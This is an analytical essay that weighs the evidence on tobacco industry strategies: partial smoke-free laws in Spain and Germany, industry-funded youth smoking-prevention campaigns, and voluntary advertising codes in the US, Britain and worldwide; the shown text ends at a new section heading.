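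The industry's supporters had held up Spain as an example, so they could welcome the ruling. Schneider and colleagues write that it made the ideas behind the accommodation programs constitutional. But the court had only required the states to be consistent. A week later it upheld Bavaria's ban, then the strictest in the country, according to JURIST's *Germany constitutional court upholds Bavaria smoking ban* (2008). The ruling does show how one exception can lead to another, because once a state had allowed smoking rooms in large restaurants, small pubs had a legal claim to an exemption. Most states chose to keep both exceptions. Bavaria also allowed some for a time, until a 2010 referendum made it fully smoke-free.

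Dutch opponents of a full ban then campaigned for "the German model". In 2010 the Netherlands exempted small bars whose owners worked alone from its ban, reportedly more than 3,000 of the country's roughly 5,500 bars.

### Did the industry write these laws?

The Spanish law closely resembled what Philip Morris had been promoting. Large venues had to separate smokers, as in Courtesy of Choice, and small ones did not, as in Traditional Hospitality. Spain was one of five countries where the company tested Traditional Hospitality in 1999, and it hired a public relations firm to run the program there. The German Cancer Research Center, in DKFZ's *The Spanish Model of Non Smoker Protection in Hospitality Venues* (2008), attributes the exemption to intervention by the tobacco lobby and the Spanish restaurant association. (Schneider worked at the same center, so the two accounts are not fully independent.)

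None of this proves that a tobacco company drafted the exemption. The company papers that researchers have found on Spain end in 2001, more than four years before the law. The files of Altadis, a Spanish cigarette maker, never became public. Legislators could also have thought of the exemption themselves, since a small bar has no room for a separate section. Schneider and colleagues say the pro-tobacco lobby got measures "resembling" the company's programs into the law, but not that the company wrote the text.

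The table doesn't answer the question either. Four of the eight places that followed Spain had an earlier Philip Morris program. Even if more of them had, it would prove little, because the programs were running in 47 countries by 1999. Philip Morris chose not to run one in Germany to avoid offending the national tobacco association.

The evidence from other countries is better. Philip Morris worked with the Belgian manufacturers' association to help draft a 1993 decree requiring workplace smoking rules to rest on "mutual tolerance" and courtesy. After Argentina's president vetoed a strict law in 1992, the company advised on a replacement bill that provided for smoking sections, but the bill did not pass. In 2008 it proposed amendments that would have added Spain's exceptions to a smoke-free bill in Guatemala.

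### The case for partial rules

A rule can be a sensible compromise even if a cigarette company wants it. About a third of German adults smoked in 2008, and some pubs had few non-smoking customers. Johannes Masing, a dissenting judge in the German case, thought the states were right to require smoke-free main rooms, even in small pubs, but he considered a ban without exceptions unconstitutional. He argued that if non-smokers already had their own rooms, forbidding smokers to meet in another room did not protect non-smokers any further and risked paternalism.

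This argument leaves out the people who work in the smoking room. That objection applies less to the Dutch exemption than to the Spanish one, because the Dutch exemption covered only bars without employees. Customers in those bars had chosen to be there, and the owner had chosen to let them smoke.

Partial rules may also be the only ones that can pass. Spain's 2006 law made offices, shops and most other workplaces smoke-free, and overall exposure to smoke fell. A bill that also covered every bar might have failed, leaving other workers unprotected. But the compromise left hospitality staff exposed. In New South Wales, which banned smoking in bars seven years later than in restaurants, Bryan-Jones and Chapman noted that hospitality venues exposed more people to smoke than any setting except the home.

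### Did partial rules delay full bans?

Campaigners have long disagreed about whether to accept a weak law and strengthen it later or hold out for a strong one. *Get it right the first time* (Glantz, 2013) describes a study of American smoking laws passed between 1970 and 2009, which concluded that the laws were "sticky", meaning they tended to stay as they were. This supports holding out, though less strongly than it seems, because places that pass weak laws often have strong opposition and might otherwise have had no law at all.

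Other countries' experience is mixed. Greece replaced its partial ban with a nearly complete one after a year. Mexico kept smoking rooms legal but in 2009 set requirements so strict that few owners could build one. From July 2010, the Czech Republic required only that restaurants put a sticker on the door showing whether they allowed smoking. The Netherlands weakened its law in 2010 by exempting small bars whose owners worked alone.

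The difference between partial and full bans is much clearer while they are in force. After France banned smoking in bars and restaurants in 2008, the share of bars where people saw others smoking fell from nearly 100% to about 4%, and was still only 6–8% five years later. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* also cites a comparison of three other countries. Full bans led more smokers to try to quit in Ireland and more to succeed in England, while the partial Dutch law had no measurable effect on quit attempts or successes. Philip Morris's own 1992 workplace figures had shown much the same pattern, so the company had good reason to prefer smoking sections.

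Spain's partial law lasted five years. During that time, researchers measured the smoke in exempt bars, and Ireland and Britain showed that full bans could work. The hospitality industry again warned of lost jobs, but parliament voted to end the exemption, and all bars and restaurants became smoke-free on January 2, 2011. The new law still let hotels allow smoking in up to 30% of their rooms, according to *Towards stronger tobacco control policies to curb the smoking epidemic in Spain*.

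The industry could no longer cite Spain as a model. García Rada (2011) reported that Armando Peruga of the World Health Organization called the change "a severe blow" and said Chile's health minister had promised to follow Spain again. *Smokefree Policies in Latin America and the Caribbean* reports that Chile had still not strengthened its law by April 2012.

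## Did the industry's youth-smoking campaigns keep young people from smoking?

Philip Morris used its accommodation programs to argue that restaurants had already dealt with smoke and needed no law. From the 1980s, cigarette makers similarly ran programs to discourage young people from smoking, and cited them when legislators proposed to restrict advertising or raise tobacco taxes. These programs became much larger than the accommodation programs. Philip Morris alone spent $657 million on youth-smoking prevention between 1998 and 2004.

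### Booklets for parents

In 1984 the Tobacco Institute and the National Association of State Boards of Education distributed *Helping Youth Decide*, a booklet that encouraged parents to talk with their children and teach them to make responsible decisions. According to the U.S. Surgeon General's *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults* (2012), the booklet accepted that young people should not smoke but gave no specific advice on preventing it. A 1987 version dealt more directly with tobacco.

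The association, an independent partner, withdrew in 1988 after a growing dispute over the content. The institute then created a replacement, the Family C.O.U.R.S.E. Consortium, which it presented as a nonprofit organization of educators and youth workers but which was closer to a front group.

### Stickers for shops

By the late 1980s many states were passing or tightening laws against selling tobacco to minors. In 1990 the Tobacco Institute launched It's the Law, a campaign that gave shops stickers, buttons and training materials explaining that minors could not legally buy cigarettes. Two years later the institute's president told state governors that it had distributed more than a million pieces of material.

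Philip Morris took over the program in 1994 and folded it into a larger one, Action Against Access, in 1995. The company promised to stop giving out free samples and to withhold its payments for shelf space from shops caught selling to minors. That year a coalition created by the industry started We Card, which supplied calendars for working out a customer's age and training videos for staff, and arranged test purchases by young people.

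### Television and schools

Philip Morris's best-known campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", ran on television from 1998 to 2002. It targeted children aged 10 to 14 and showed confident teenagers giving their reasons for not smoking. A second campaign, "Talk. They'll Listen", ran from 1999 to 2006 and urged parents to discuss smoking with their children. Lorillard's slogan was "Tobacco Is Whacko if You're a Teen".

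Between 1999 and 2003, adolescents were as likely to see the two companies' advertisements as those of all the state and national anti-smoking programs combined. But adults saw the companies' advertisements more often than adolescents did. The campaign for parents would explain some of that, though reaching adults also suited companies that wanted voters and jurors to know about their efforts.

In schools, Philip Morris and Brown & Williamson mostly paid for LifeSkills Training, a course that somebody else had written. Its 12 units covered subjects such as peer pressure, anxiety and self-esteem, and government-funded research had found that it reduced smoking. Philip Morris reported giving schools in 24 states more than $37 million for the course between 1999 and 2007, enough to reach over a million students.

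Other partners were harder to win over. In 1999 Philip Morris gave $1.7 million to the council that runs 4-H, a national youth organization linked to the Department of Agriculture, to design a prevention program. Twenty-seven of the 50 state 4-H organizations refused to take part. In 2000 Philip Morris sent schools free book covers printed with "Think. Don't Smoke" and its name, and some schools complained that the company was really promoting cigarettes. Ellen Merlo, a Philip Morris vice president, later conceded that people might not be ready for the company "to supply something like a book cover".

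### An adult choice

Most of the programs described smoking as an adult choice that children should put off. They attributed underage smoking to friends, parents and careless shopkeepers. They generally left out addiction, disease and advertising, and did not advise parents to set an example by quitting. LifeSkills was a partial exception, since it covered the long-term health effects of smoking and general advertising techniques, though not tobacco advertising in particular.

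Critics thought the message might backfire. In 1992 the researchers Joseph DiFranza and Timothy McAfee warned that another Tobacco Institute booklet, *Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No*, made tobacco a "forbidden fruit". A 13-year-old who wants to seem grown up may find smoking more attractive because it is an adult habit, and cigarette advertisements had long relied on that appeal.

In a 1996 study, seventh-graders in Memphis, Tennessee, compared the approach of the institute's booklet, *Tobacco: Helping Youth Say No*, with that of an American Lung Association booklet. They rated the association's approach as more effective on six of seven topics, partly because the institute's booklet left out four of the six, including the health effects of smoking and how to quit. The students also preferred the association's approach on the two topics that both booklets covered, peer pressure and responsible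 decisions. They preferred the institute's approach only on the law against underage smoking, which the association's booklet did not cover. The ratings do not measure which booklet would have kept more students from smoking.

### What the programs were for

In *Tobacco industry youth smoking prevention programs*, Landman, Ling and Glantz (2002) argue from the industry's files that the companies started the programs to head off legislation. One of the earliest documents they cite, a Tobacco Institute presentation from about 1982 or 1983, before *Helping Youth Decide* appeared, suggested that a program discouraging adolescents from smoking "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

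In a 1991 document, Philip Morris said it would judge its youth programs by whether legislators introduced and passed fewer bills "restricting or banning our sales and marketing activities" and whether laws favorable to the industry passed. UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002) reports that three researchers examined nearly 500 documents and found no company study of whether the programs reduced smoking. They did find that the Tobacco Institute had asked its lobbyists in the mid-1980s to rate the programs as a legislative tool.

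The institute was also thinking about its opponents. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023), a fact sheet that is hostile to the industry but quotes the documents at length, reproduces a 1991 discussion paper on the benefits of the youth program. One was reinforcing the belief that peer pressure, not advertising, caused youth smoking. Another was "seizing the political center and forcing the anti-smokers to an extreme", much as the Accommodation Program's welcoming signs had made that program's critics look intolerant.

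Lobbyists used the programs to oppose tobacco restrictions and taxes. In a talk quoted in SourceWatch's *Helping Youth Decide*, a Tobacco Institute representative said that colleagues had used the booklet program to prevent a ban on free samples in New Hampshire and a ban on transit advertising in Maryland. The representative also said that testimony about the booklet had helped defeat a half-cent cigarette tax in California that would have paid for anti-smoking education in schools. In 1996 the institute argued that the FDA did not need to restrict cigarette advertising near schools because We Card was "now making a measurable difference".

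The industry sometimes used its retailer programs to oppose enforcement of the laws they advertised. A 1995 memo to Philip Morris's David Laufer, quoted in SourceWatch's *Ask First, It's the Law*, proposed using It's the Law spokespeople in Alabama to oppose a fee on retailers. The state would have used the fee to pay for more staff to catch shops that sold to minors.

DiFranza and a colleague studied bills on sales to minors that the industry's supporters had introduced in 12 states. Some would have preempted stricter local laws or required proof that a shopkeeper had intended to sell to a minor. Others would have made it illegal for minors to buy tobacco, which would have prevented inspectors from sending teenagers into shops as test buyers, the usual way to find out who was breaking the law.

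A program with a political motive can still succeed, since a company that wants credit for reducing youth smoking could earn it by reducing youth smoking. In a 1995 draft speech, Philip Morris's president, Joseph Morgan, warned that the company would face "severe marketing restrictions in a very short time" unless it quickly demonstrated responsibility. An executive with that fear might well have wanted a program that worked. But the company had chosen to measure success by counting legislative bills, so its managers could meet their goals whether or not the program persuaded any child not to smoke.

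### The racketeering judgment

In her 2006 racketeering judgment, Judge Kessler called the youth programs "not designed to effectively prevent youth smoking", as CNNMoney (2006) reported. She wrote that the internal documents suggested the companies had designed them "for public relations rather than efficacy". She also found that the companies were still reaching young people with marketing themes that appealed to them and advertisements in publications they read.

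Kessler compared Philip Morris's spending on youth-smoking prevention with its spending on promotion. In 2003 the company budgeted $110 million for prevention, some of which went to programs for adults who wanted to quit. That year it spent more than $7.1 billion on sales incentives and promotions, about 65 times as much. Most cigarette marketing money in this period paid for discounts, so the larger figure covers much more than advertising. But discounts also make cigarettes easier for teenagers to afford.

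### Did shops stop selling to minors?

In 1991 DiFranza and Linda Brown surveyed 156 tobacco retailers in Massachusetts and found that only seven were taking part in the program (*The Tobacco Institute's "It's the Law" campaign*, 1992). Six of those were willing to sell cigarettes to minors, as were 131 of the other 149, or 88%. Seven shops are too few to show whether joining made a difference. The low participation is more informative, given how much material the institute said it had sent out.

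A later study, *Youth access to tobacco* (DiFranza, Savageau and Aisquith, 1996), included more participating shops. Twelve young people made 480 attempts to buy tobacco in Massachusetts. Half of the sellers they tried were in "It's the Law" or a similar program, and these shops were as likely to sell to them as the others.

We Card did little better in California. Shops that displayed its signs sold to minors about as often as shops with no signs, and more often than shops with government signs. Shops with both kinds complied more often. The government signs may not be the reason, because a shopkeeper who puts one up may already be more careful, or may work in a town that inspects more often.

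Philip Morris had promised penalties as well as signs, but two years after Action Against Access began, it had penalized only 16 retailers. At least four states sent the company lists of retailers convicted of selling to minors, and it did not respond. Warren Rudman, a former US senator who audited the program, found that the company had not fully carried it out and that retailers did not take it seriously.

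Tobacco-control researchers also disagree about whether stopping shops from selling to minors would have reduced smoking, since teenagers can get cigarettes from older friends. Glantz and Caroline Fichtenberg reviewed studies from 1985 to 2001 and found no connection between how well shops obeyed the law and how many young people smoked, according to HealthDay. DiFranza thought the earlier results were inconclusive because many states had enforced their laws weakly. His 2009 national study examined enforcement between 1997 and 2003, after Congress had made states test shops by sending in underage buyers. He told Medical Xpress (2009) that the study showed enforcing the laws reduced youth smoking.

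The industry could support such laws without losing many sales if Glantz is right. But if DiFranza is right, inspections were worthwhile, and the industry's opposition to the Alabama fee did more harm than its stickers could have offset.

### Did the television advertisements work?

In 2000 the American Legacy Foundation launched a rival national campaign, "truth", which researchers could compare with "Think. Don't Smoke". Its advertisements featured rebellious teenagers and attacked the tobacco companies for their marketing and for obscuring the health effects of smoking.

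*Getting to the truth* (Farrelly, Healton and colleagues, 2002) used two telephone surveys of 12- to 17-year-olds, one before the "truth" campaign began and one ten months into it. Young people who remembered the "truth" advertisements were less likely to intend to smoke. Those who remembered "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely to intend to smoke and less likely to say they wanted cigarette companies to go out of business. The foundation that ran "truth" published its own report the same month, in which it judged its campaign against a competitor's.

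The main difficulty is that the survey measured teenagers' memory of the advertisements and their intentions to smoke at the same time. Teenagers who were already curious about smoking or liked cigarette companies may have paid more attention to a cigarette company's advertisements. The advertisements would then seem to have caused attitudes these teenagers already had.

One solution is to survey the same people more than once. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) surveyed nearly 35,000 students in seven communities in 2000 and followed them until 2002, though only 47% completed all three surveys. To see who changed their minds, they looked at students who at first did not intend to smoke soon.

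Compared with students who rarely saw "Think. Don't Smoke", the odds of coming to intend to smoke were 47% higher for students who remembered seeing it sometimes and 76% higher for those who remembered seeing it often. The odds are the share of students who came to intend to smoke divided by the share who did not. But the difference between 47% and 76% could have been chance, and the campaign had no link with the study's four other measures of intention. Students who remembered the campaign were also no more or less likely than others to start smoking.

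Some of the study's other results favored the campaign. Among students at low risk of smoking, those who often saw "Think. Don't Smoke" were more likely than those who rarely did to disapprove of smoking by people their age, to think that not smoking expressed independence, and to think that smoking would kill one in three people who started by 18. The odds of each were about 40% higher. The study found almost no such benefit among the students who most needed persuading, those who had tried smoking or were open to it.

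"Truth" appeared to do much better. Students who remembered it well had 25% lower odds of becoming smokers. But the study began as an experiment in which the researchers randomly chose some communities to receive extra "truth" advertising. The extra advertising made only a modest difference to how many students knew of the campaign, and no significant difference to their attitudes or smoking. The researchers then compared students by what they remembered. Seven communities may have been too few to detect an effect, but the experiment leaves open the possibility that students who remember anti-smoking advertisements differ in other ways from those who don't. The same doubt applies to the bad results for Philip Morris's campaign.

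Wakefield, Terry-McElrath and colleagues (2006), in *Effect of televised, tobacco company-funded smoking prevention advertising*, used television ratings rather than students' memories to estimate exposure to the campaigns. They combined surveys of more than 100,000 students in grades 8, 10 and 12 from 1999 to 2002 with estimates of how much of each campaign had reached the area around each school in the four months before the survey. They adjusted for cigarette prices, smoke-free laws, television viewing and the students' backgrounds.

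More exposure to the advertisements aimed at young people was associated with stronger intentions to smoke in grade 8, but not with smoking in any grade. The advertisements aimed at parents had worse results. In grades 10 and 12, students in areas that received more of them thought smoking less harmful, approved of it more and were more likely to intend to smoke. Their odds of having smoked in the past month were 12% higher (margin of error 4% to 19%). If 25% of a group smoked, 12% higher odds would raise that to about 27%. Wakefield and her colleagues suggested that older teenagers reject messages that rely on their parents' authority.

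Some unmeasured difference between the areas could account for an effect as small as two percentage points, so the study does not prove that the parents' campaign made teenagers smoke. It is better evidence that the campaigns did little to reduce smoking, because a survey of 100,000 students would probably have detected a large reduction.

Experiments can establish cause and effect more firmly because researchers decide who sees which advertisement. In a series of such studies, young people generally rated the companies' advertisements less effective than those of health organizations. But participants have to watch the advertisements, and they answer questions soon afterward, so these studies can't measure whether anyone smokes a year later.

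Experiments can measure an immediate change in opinion. In one, Californians aged 14 to 17 who watched the industry's advertisements felt more favorably toward tobacco companies than those who watched advertisements from the "truth" campaign or about drunk driving. The strongest evidence that the industry's campaigns changed anything concerns the companies' reputation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 2025 review, concludes that the industry's youth programs either had no effect on youth smoking or increased it. The studies of television advertising are better evidence for no effect than for an increase.

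### Did the school course work?

The companies did pay for an evaluation of LifeSkills. A firm called Interactive followed sixth-graders who took the course, including 1,985 from the national program and 2,452 from West Virginia, and 547 who did not. After a year, the students who took the course knew more about what smoking does to the body than those who didn't, but their decision-making skills had declined.

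Smoking increased in both groups. Sixth-graders tend to smoke more as they get older whatever they learn at school, so the increase doesn't show that the course failed, though critics have treated it as a sign that it did. A better test would have been whether smoking rose more slowly among students who took the course. Interactive never made that comparison, saying the two groups were too different. The companies kept funding the course without knowing whether it worked under their sponsorship.

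### The companies' defense

Philip Morris's executives said they did not want children to smoke, and pointed to the company's spending on youth smoking prevention, which a spokeswoman put at more than $1 billion by 2006. In court, company witnesses cited the number of people the advertisements had reached, including 90% of 10- to 14-year-olds. They said much less about whether those children went on to smoke, although the companies evaluated their ordinary marketing in detail.

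Carolyn Levy, who directed Philip Morris's youth programs, testified that the programs aimed to delay smoking until age 18. HealthDay's *Big Tobacco's Anti-Smoking Ads Boost Teen Smoking* quotes Wakefield and her colleagues' objection that public health campaigns aim to keep people from ever starting. Levy's aim was still worth pursuing, because most smokers start in adolescence and some people who reached 18 without smoking would probably never have begun. But for the same reason, Philip Morris would have lost many future customers if its programs had achieved that aim.

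Philip Morris responded to criticism by cutting back "Think. Don't Smoke" after Farrelly's study in 2002 and taking "Talk. They'll Listen" off television after Wakefield's in 2006. It may have done so only to protect its image, since the campaigns were by then attracting bad publicity. In 2008 its website still cited the company's own weaker data as evidence that the parents' campaign had helped.

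### Juul's school program

Juul Labs, then the leading American e-cigarette maker, began approaching schools in 2018, when public concern about teenagers using its products was growing. It offered school districts $10,000 to teach its prevention course, according to *Tobacco Industry Sponsored Youth Prevention Programs in Schools*, a brief by the CDC, the US government's public health agency. Independent reviewers found that the course was not based on evidence of what works. It included mindfulness exercises, which nobody had shown to prevent vaping, and did not mention Juul or the industry's part in attracting young users. Juul dropped the program after criticism from the press and health groups.

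That year Juul also announced a three-year, $30 million campaign against underage vaping. Watts and colleagues cite a later review that found the company spent more on advertising its own responsibility than on prevention. Juul did not place the prevention advertisements where they would reach parents, and it concentrated the advertisements about its image in areas where officials were investigating its marketing.

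Older companies have continued some of their programs on a smaller scale. RJ Reynolds kept Right Decisions, Right Now, a course for grades 5 to 9, and extended it to cover e-cigarettes. But cigarette makers no longer try to match the health campaigns' television advertising. In 2021 they spent $1.8 million on advertisements to prevent youth smoking and more than 4,000 times as much, $8 billion, on marketing cigarettes.

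## Did voluntary marketing codes restrain advertising or delay laws against it?

The youth-smoking campaigns did nothing to limit the companies' own advertising. Cigarette makers responded to complaints about their advertising by adopting voluntary codes, which are rules of conduct that companies write and enforce themselves. In principle, a code could achieve more than the campaigns, since a company has far more control over its advertisements than over whether children smoke. But a code could also give legislators a reason not to restrict advertising by law.

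### The Cigarette Advertising Code

On January 11, 1964, the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking was a health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed requiring health warnings on packs and in advertisements and held hearings in March. In late April, nine cigarette makers announced the Cigarette Advertising Code.

Time called the code "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. The companies had started discussing a code before the committee reported, after checking with the Justice Department that agreeing on common rules wouldn't break antitrust law. According to EBSCO, they also wanted to show Congress that they were willing to regulate themselves and that the FTC stood in their way. They had less need to win back frightened smokers, since Time's *Tobacco* reported that cigarette shipments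 that April were almost 5% higher than a year earlier.

Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, a master's thesis by a former advertising man, reprints the code. These were its main rules:

- Companies could not advertise in programs or publications "directed primarily" to people under 21, in school or college media, or in comic books.
- They could not give samples to people under 21 or promote cigarettes on campuses.
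- Models had to be at least 25 and look it, and athletes could not appear as smokers.
- Advertisements could not present smoking as "essential to social prominence, distinction, success, or sexual attraction".
- Health claims needed scientific support or a disclaimer, unless the code's administrator judged them immaterial.

The administrator was not allowed to have any financial interest in tobacco. With few exceptions, companies had to submit every advertisement to him before using it. He could demand company documents, publicize a violation and charge the company up to $100,000 for it. The companies chose Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey. He met first with the FTC, the Surgeon General and a new council of anti-smoking organizations. He worried that an advertising man on his staff might be "too permissive".

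The maximum penalty was small for these companies, which together spent some $200 million a year on advertising. It was less than half of one percent of the average company's advertising budget of about $22 million. There seems to be no record that any company ever paid it. Meyner could stop an advertisement before it ran, so this doesn't prove that he was lenient. But some of the rules prohibited very little. For example, an advertisement could show smokers falling in love without suggesting that cigarettes were "essential" to it. Producers of television commercials told the trade press that the commercials they were shooting already followed most of the code.

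### What Congress did next

Several of the industry's critics in Congress welcomed the code. Representative Morris Udall, who had accused cigarette makers of luring young people into smoking, said they deserved "commendation for taking such a big stride". Senator Maurine Neuberger also praised it at first, but pointed out that it did not require a health warning. At a hearing in June, she said the industry had shown "the limits of its capacity for self-regulation".

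The FTC was not persuaded either. During the same hearings its chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, handed out copies of an order the commission had already approved. It required a warning on packs from January 1, 1965, and in advertisements from July 1. In August the chairman of the House commerce committee asked the FTC to let Congress deal with the matter, and the FTC postponed the first deadline. Pontius concluded that friendly legislators had stopped the FTC after the code alone had failed to.

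In 1965 Congress required a warning on packs but barred the FTC for four years from requiring one in advertisements. This suited the companies. Bowman Gray, chairman of RJ Reynolds, had said that warnings on packs were enough and that warning people in an advertisement "would subvert the purpose of advertising". Cigarette makers did not have to put the warning in their printed advertisements until early 1972, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969*. That was about six and a half years later than the FTC had ordered.

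It is hard to say how much of this delay the code caused. Legislators from tobacco states opposed the FTC's order anyway, the advertising trade called it unconstitutional, and even the Surgeon General doubted that the FTC had the authority to issue it. There is better evidence that the code slowed the FTC afterward. Warren Braren, who had managed the New York office of the broadcasters' own advertising code, petitioned the FTC in November 1970. He wrote in his letter, reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1970), that under the 1965 law there had been a "tacit understanding" that the FTC would be patient while the cigarette makers and broadcasters tried to regulate themselves.

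The FTC told Congress that its reports showed "the futility in relying upon voluntary regulation", and Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio starting January 2, 1971. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris and chairman of the Tobacco Institute, had promised Congress in 1969 that the companies would follow the code in their remaining advertising. But according to Braren, the code's office closed on August 1, 1970, without a public announcement.

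The companies kept citing the code. The Tobacco Institute featured it in a 1972 publication called *Voluntary Initiatives of a Responsible Industry*, and in 1979 the president of the cigarette maker Liggett cited it in a letter to the US health secretary. When the industry reissued the code in 1990, a Lorillard lawyer wrote that the reissue would come "with much fanfare and P.R." The new version had no administrator or penalties.

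### Did the advertisements change?

In 1967 the FTC found that the companies had made only minor changes to some advertisements and had kept the same themes, according to *Written Direct Examination of Dean Krugman, Ph.D*, the testimony of an advertising professor who was a government witness in the racketeering case. *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States* (Richards, Tye and Fischer, 1996) compared the code with 32 years of cigarette advertising and concluded that the companies had regularly violated its main provisions "in the spirit and the letter". A historical review like this can show that companies broke the code, but not how they would have advertised without it.

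Other researchers asked people what they saw in the advertisements. *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation*, a National Cancer Institute chapter, describes a study in which more than 500 people judged the ages of cigarette models. For four of the models, between 76% and 91% of participants thought the person was under 25. The models may have been older, but the code also forbade making them look under 25. In another study, for each of four brands, at least half of students aged 10 to 15 thought the advertisements linked smoking with popularity. This is weaker evidence of a violation, because children may associate any attractive person with popularity, and the code only prohibited presenting smoking as essential to it.

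The companies' marketing plans targeted young adults. RJ Reynolds's 1990 plan for Camel called for a "single-minded focus" on young adult smokers, with emphasis on men aged 18 to 20. Philip Morris's 1988 plan for Virginia Slims included free samples for women aged 18 to 24 at beach resorts in Florida and Texas. Giving samples to the younger women in that group would have broken the code.

It is less clear whether the Camel plan broke the code. The code forbade advertising in media "directed primarily" to people under 21, not all advertising that reached 18-year-olds, and the companies never defined "primarily". Their expert witness argued that the rule covered where an advertisement appeared, not marketing in general. But the plan plainly broke a much broader promise the companies had made in public. In 1983, a Tobacco Institute spokeswoman said on national television that nobody should consider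 smoking before "the age of maturity", which she put at 21.

Not everyone who was supposed to apply the rules understood them. Richard Camisa, who placed Philip Morris's magazine advertisements in the late 1990s, testified that the rule on social prominence and sexual attraction "could mean different things to different people", and he could not give an example of an advertisement that would break it.

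Braren considered the code weak, but he supplies the best evidence that it did restrain some advertising. While its rules on health claims were in force, companies could not emphasize a cigarette's filter or mention "activated charcoal", and they could call a cigarette mild only if they made clear that they meant the taste. By 1970 Lark was advertising a "gas-trap filter" that worked "just like a gas mask". Braren wanted the FTC to act, so he had reason to choose the worst examples, but such advertisements would have been hard to get past Meyner in 1965.

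Those rules did not last long. In 1960 the companies had voluntarily stopped advertising tar and nicotine levels, an arrangement that the FTC later counted among its early initiatives on cigarette advertising. In March 1966 the commission reversed its position and told the companies that factual statements of these levels were acceptable. Meyner refused to accept the change. Lorillard resigned from the code that same month, and American Tobacco had also left by 1967. They could then advertise their new low-tar brands, True and Carlton respectively, without his approval. The code's rules on health claims were deleted altogether. The FTC now wanted smokers to know the figures, so the two companies had not defied it by leaving, but they had shown that a company could leave the code as soon as a rule kept it from a good opportunity.

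### When a code pays

A company does not have to expect a code to stop a law. It is enough if the code makes the law less likely. Suppose a law would cost a company 100 in lost profits, and there is a 60% chance that the legislature will pass it. The company's expected loss is 60. If a code cuts the chance to 30%, the expected loss falls to 30, so the company gains from any code that costs it less than the difference:

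(0.6 − 0.3) × 100 = 30

If the law would be worth 100 to the public, a 30-point drop in its likelihood is an expected loss of 30, so the code has to be worth more than 30 for the public to come out ahead. Suppose a code costs the company 5 and is worth 10 to the public. The company is then 25 better off and the public is 20 worse off, even though the company keeps its word.

Both sides can also gain. A code that costs the company 20 and is worth 40 to the public leaves each of them 10 better off. This requires the code to benefit the public more than the law would for each dollar it costs the company. That is possible, since companies often know the cheapest way to solve a problem. It is less likely when the problem is effective advertising, because the advertisements that recruit the most smokers also cost the company the most to give up.

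*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, develops this argument more fully. It models companies that decide how far to restrain themselves before consumers decide whether to organize and lobby for a law. Organizing is expensive, so if the companies offer enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the effort and consumers don't organize. Because they can still choose to fight, consumers who accept the companies' offer are presumably no worse off than if they had fought, and both sides save the cost of a political battle. The paper also found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that the threat of regulation does make companies restrain themselves.

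The model is more favorable to codes than the tobacco record is, mainly because it assumes that consumers know what they are getting and that the restraint lasts, as it would if a factory had installed cleaner equipment. A legislator in 1964 could read the code but could not know how Meyner would apply it, and the companies could drop it whenever they liked. The code also did not satisfy the health groups enough to keep them from organizing, and they formed their national council less than three months after the companies announced it. If the code delayed anything, it did so by impressing politicians with a promise, which would not have been enough in the model.

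### Britain's negotiated agreements

The British government banned cigarette advertising on television in 1965, but it dealt with most other tobacco marketing through agreements negotiated with the companies. In 1971, while Parliament was considering a backbench bill to require health warnings, ministers announced that the manufacturers had agreed to print one on every pack. Later agreements, renegotiated every few years, covered advertising and sports sponsorship.

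This agreement had an advantage over the American code, because the government could keep asking for more and threaten to legislate if it was refused, and the rules did become stricter. However, the companies only had to offer enough to make a law unattractive to the ministers of the day, some of whom did not want one anyway. Officials who might have drafted a law were now responsible for the agreement and had to defend it as a success.

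The companies also found ways to advertise within the rules. Since British advertisements could not associate smoking with social or sexual success, agencies dropped people and used surreal images. Silk Cut became famous for pictures of purple silk with a cut in it. *Key Principles of Tobacco Promotion and Rationales for Regulation* suggests that companies may have linked their brands to a color in this way so that they could keep using it if laws became stricter. Advertisements without smokers may have appealed less to teenagers than those with cowboys, but they kept the brands in view.

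From 1986 a joint committee of officials and industry representatives monitored the agreements. It could report a breach but not fine anyone. Parliament passed a ban in 2002, and most remaining tobacco advertising ended in February 2003, about 32 years after the first agreement. Each government could cite the agreements when doctors asked for a law, but they did not necessarily delay the ban by 32 years, because no government in the 1970s was close to proposing one.

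### A global code and a global treaty

The American code did not apply abroad. For example, the actor James Coburn appeared in a Japanese television commercial for Lark, although the code ruled out celebrities who appealed to the young. In September 2001 three multinationals announced a worldwide code, which could have closed this gap. By then governments were negotiating the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. *Global Health Governance and the Commercial Sector* quotes a company document on the treaty's "unprecedented challenge to the tobacco industry's freedom to continue doing business".

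Mamudu, Hammond and Glantz traced the origins of the new code in *Project Cerberus* (2008), a study of the companies' documents. Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International had been working on the code since 1999 as an alternative to the treaty. They planned to have an independent body audit their compliance, which would have answered the most obvious objection to a voluntary code. Some of the rules in the International Marketing Standards they announced were specific. Models again had to be at least 25, and at least three quarters of a publication's readers had to be adults. But the standards did not include an independent body to check that the companies followed the rules.

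The standards did not stop the 2003 treaty, which commits governments to ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow. The companies kept offering the standards to individual governments. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* (Amul, Tan and van der Eijk, 2020) found that multinationals promoted voluntary rules in the region to weaken laws on marketing and ingredient disclosure, and to supersede the treaty.

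Governments cannot sue companies for breaking voluntary marketing codes, because the codes have no legal force. Binding rules can be enforced, but companies can challenge them in court. Tobacco companies have sued Malaysia's health ministry three times, over price increases and a requirement that the ministry approve cigarette prices. Industry lobbying against health warnings there also led to weaker regulations from 1970 to 1995, according to Amul and colleagues.

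### The case for codes

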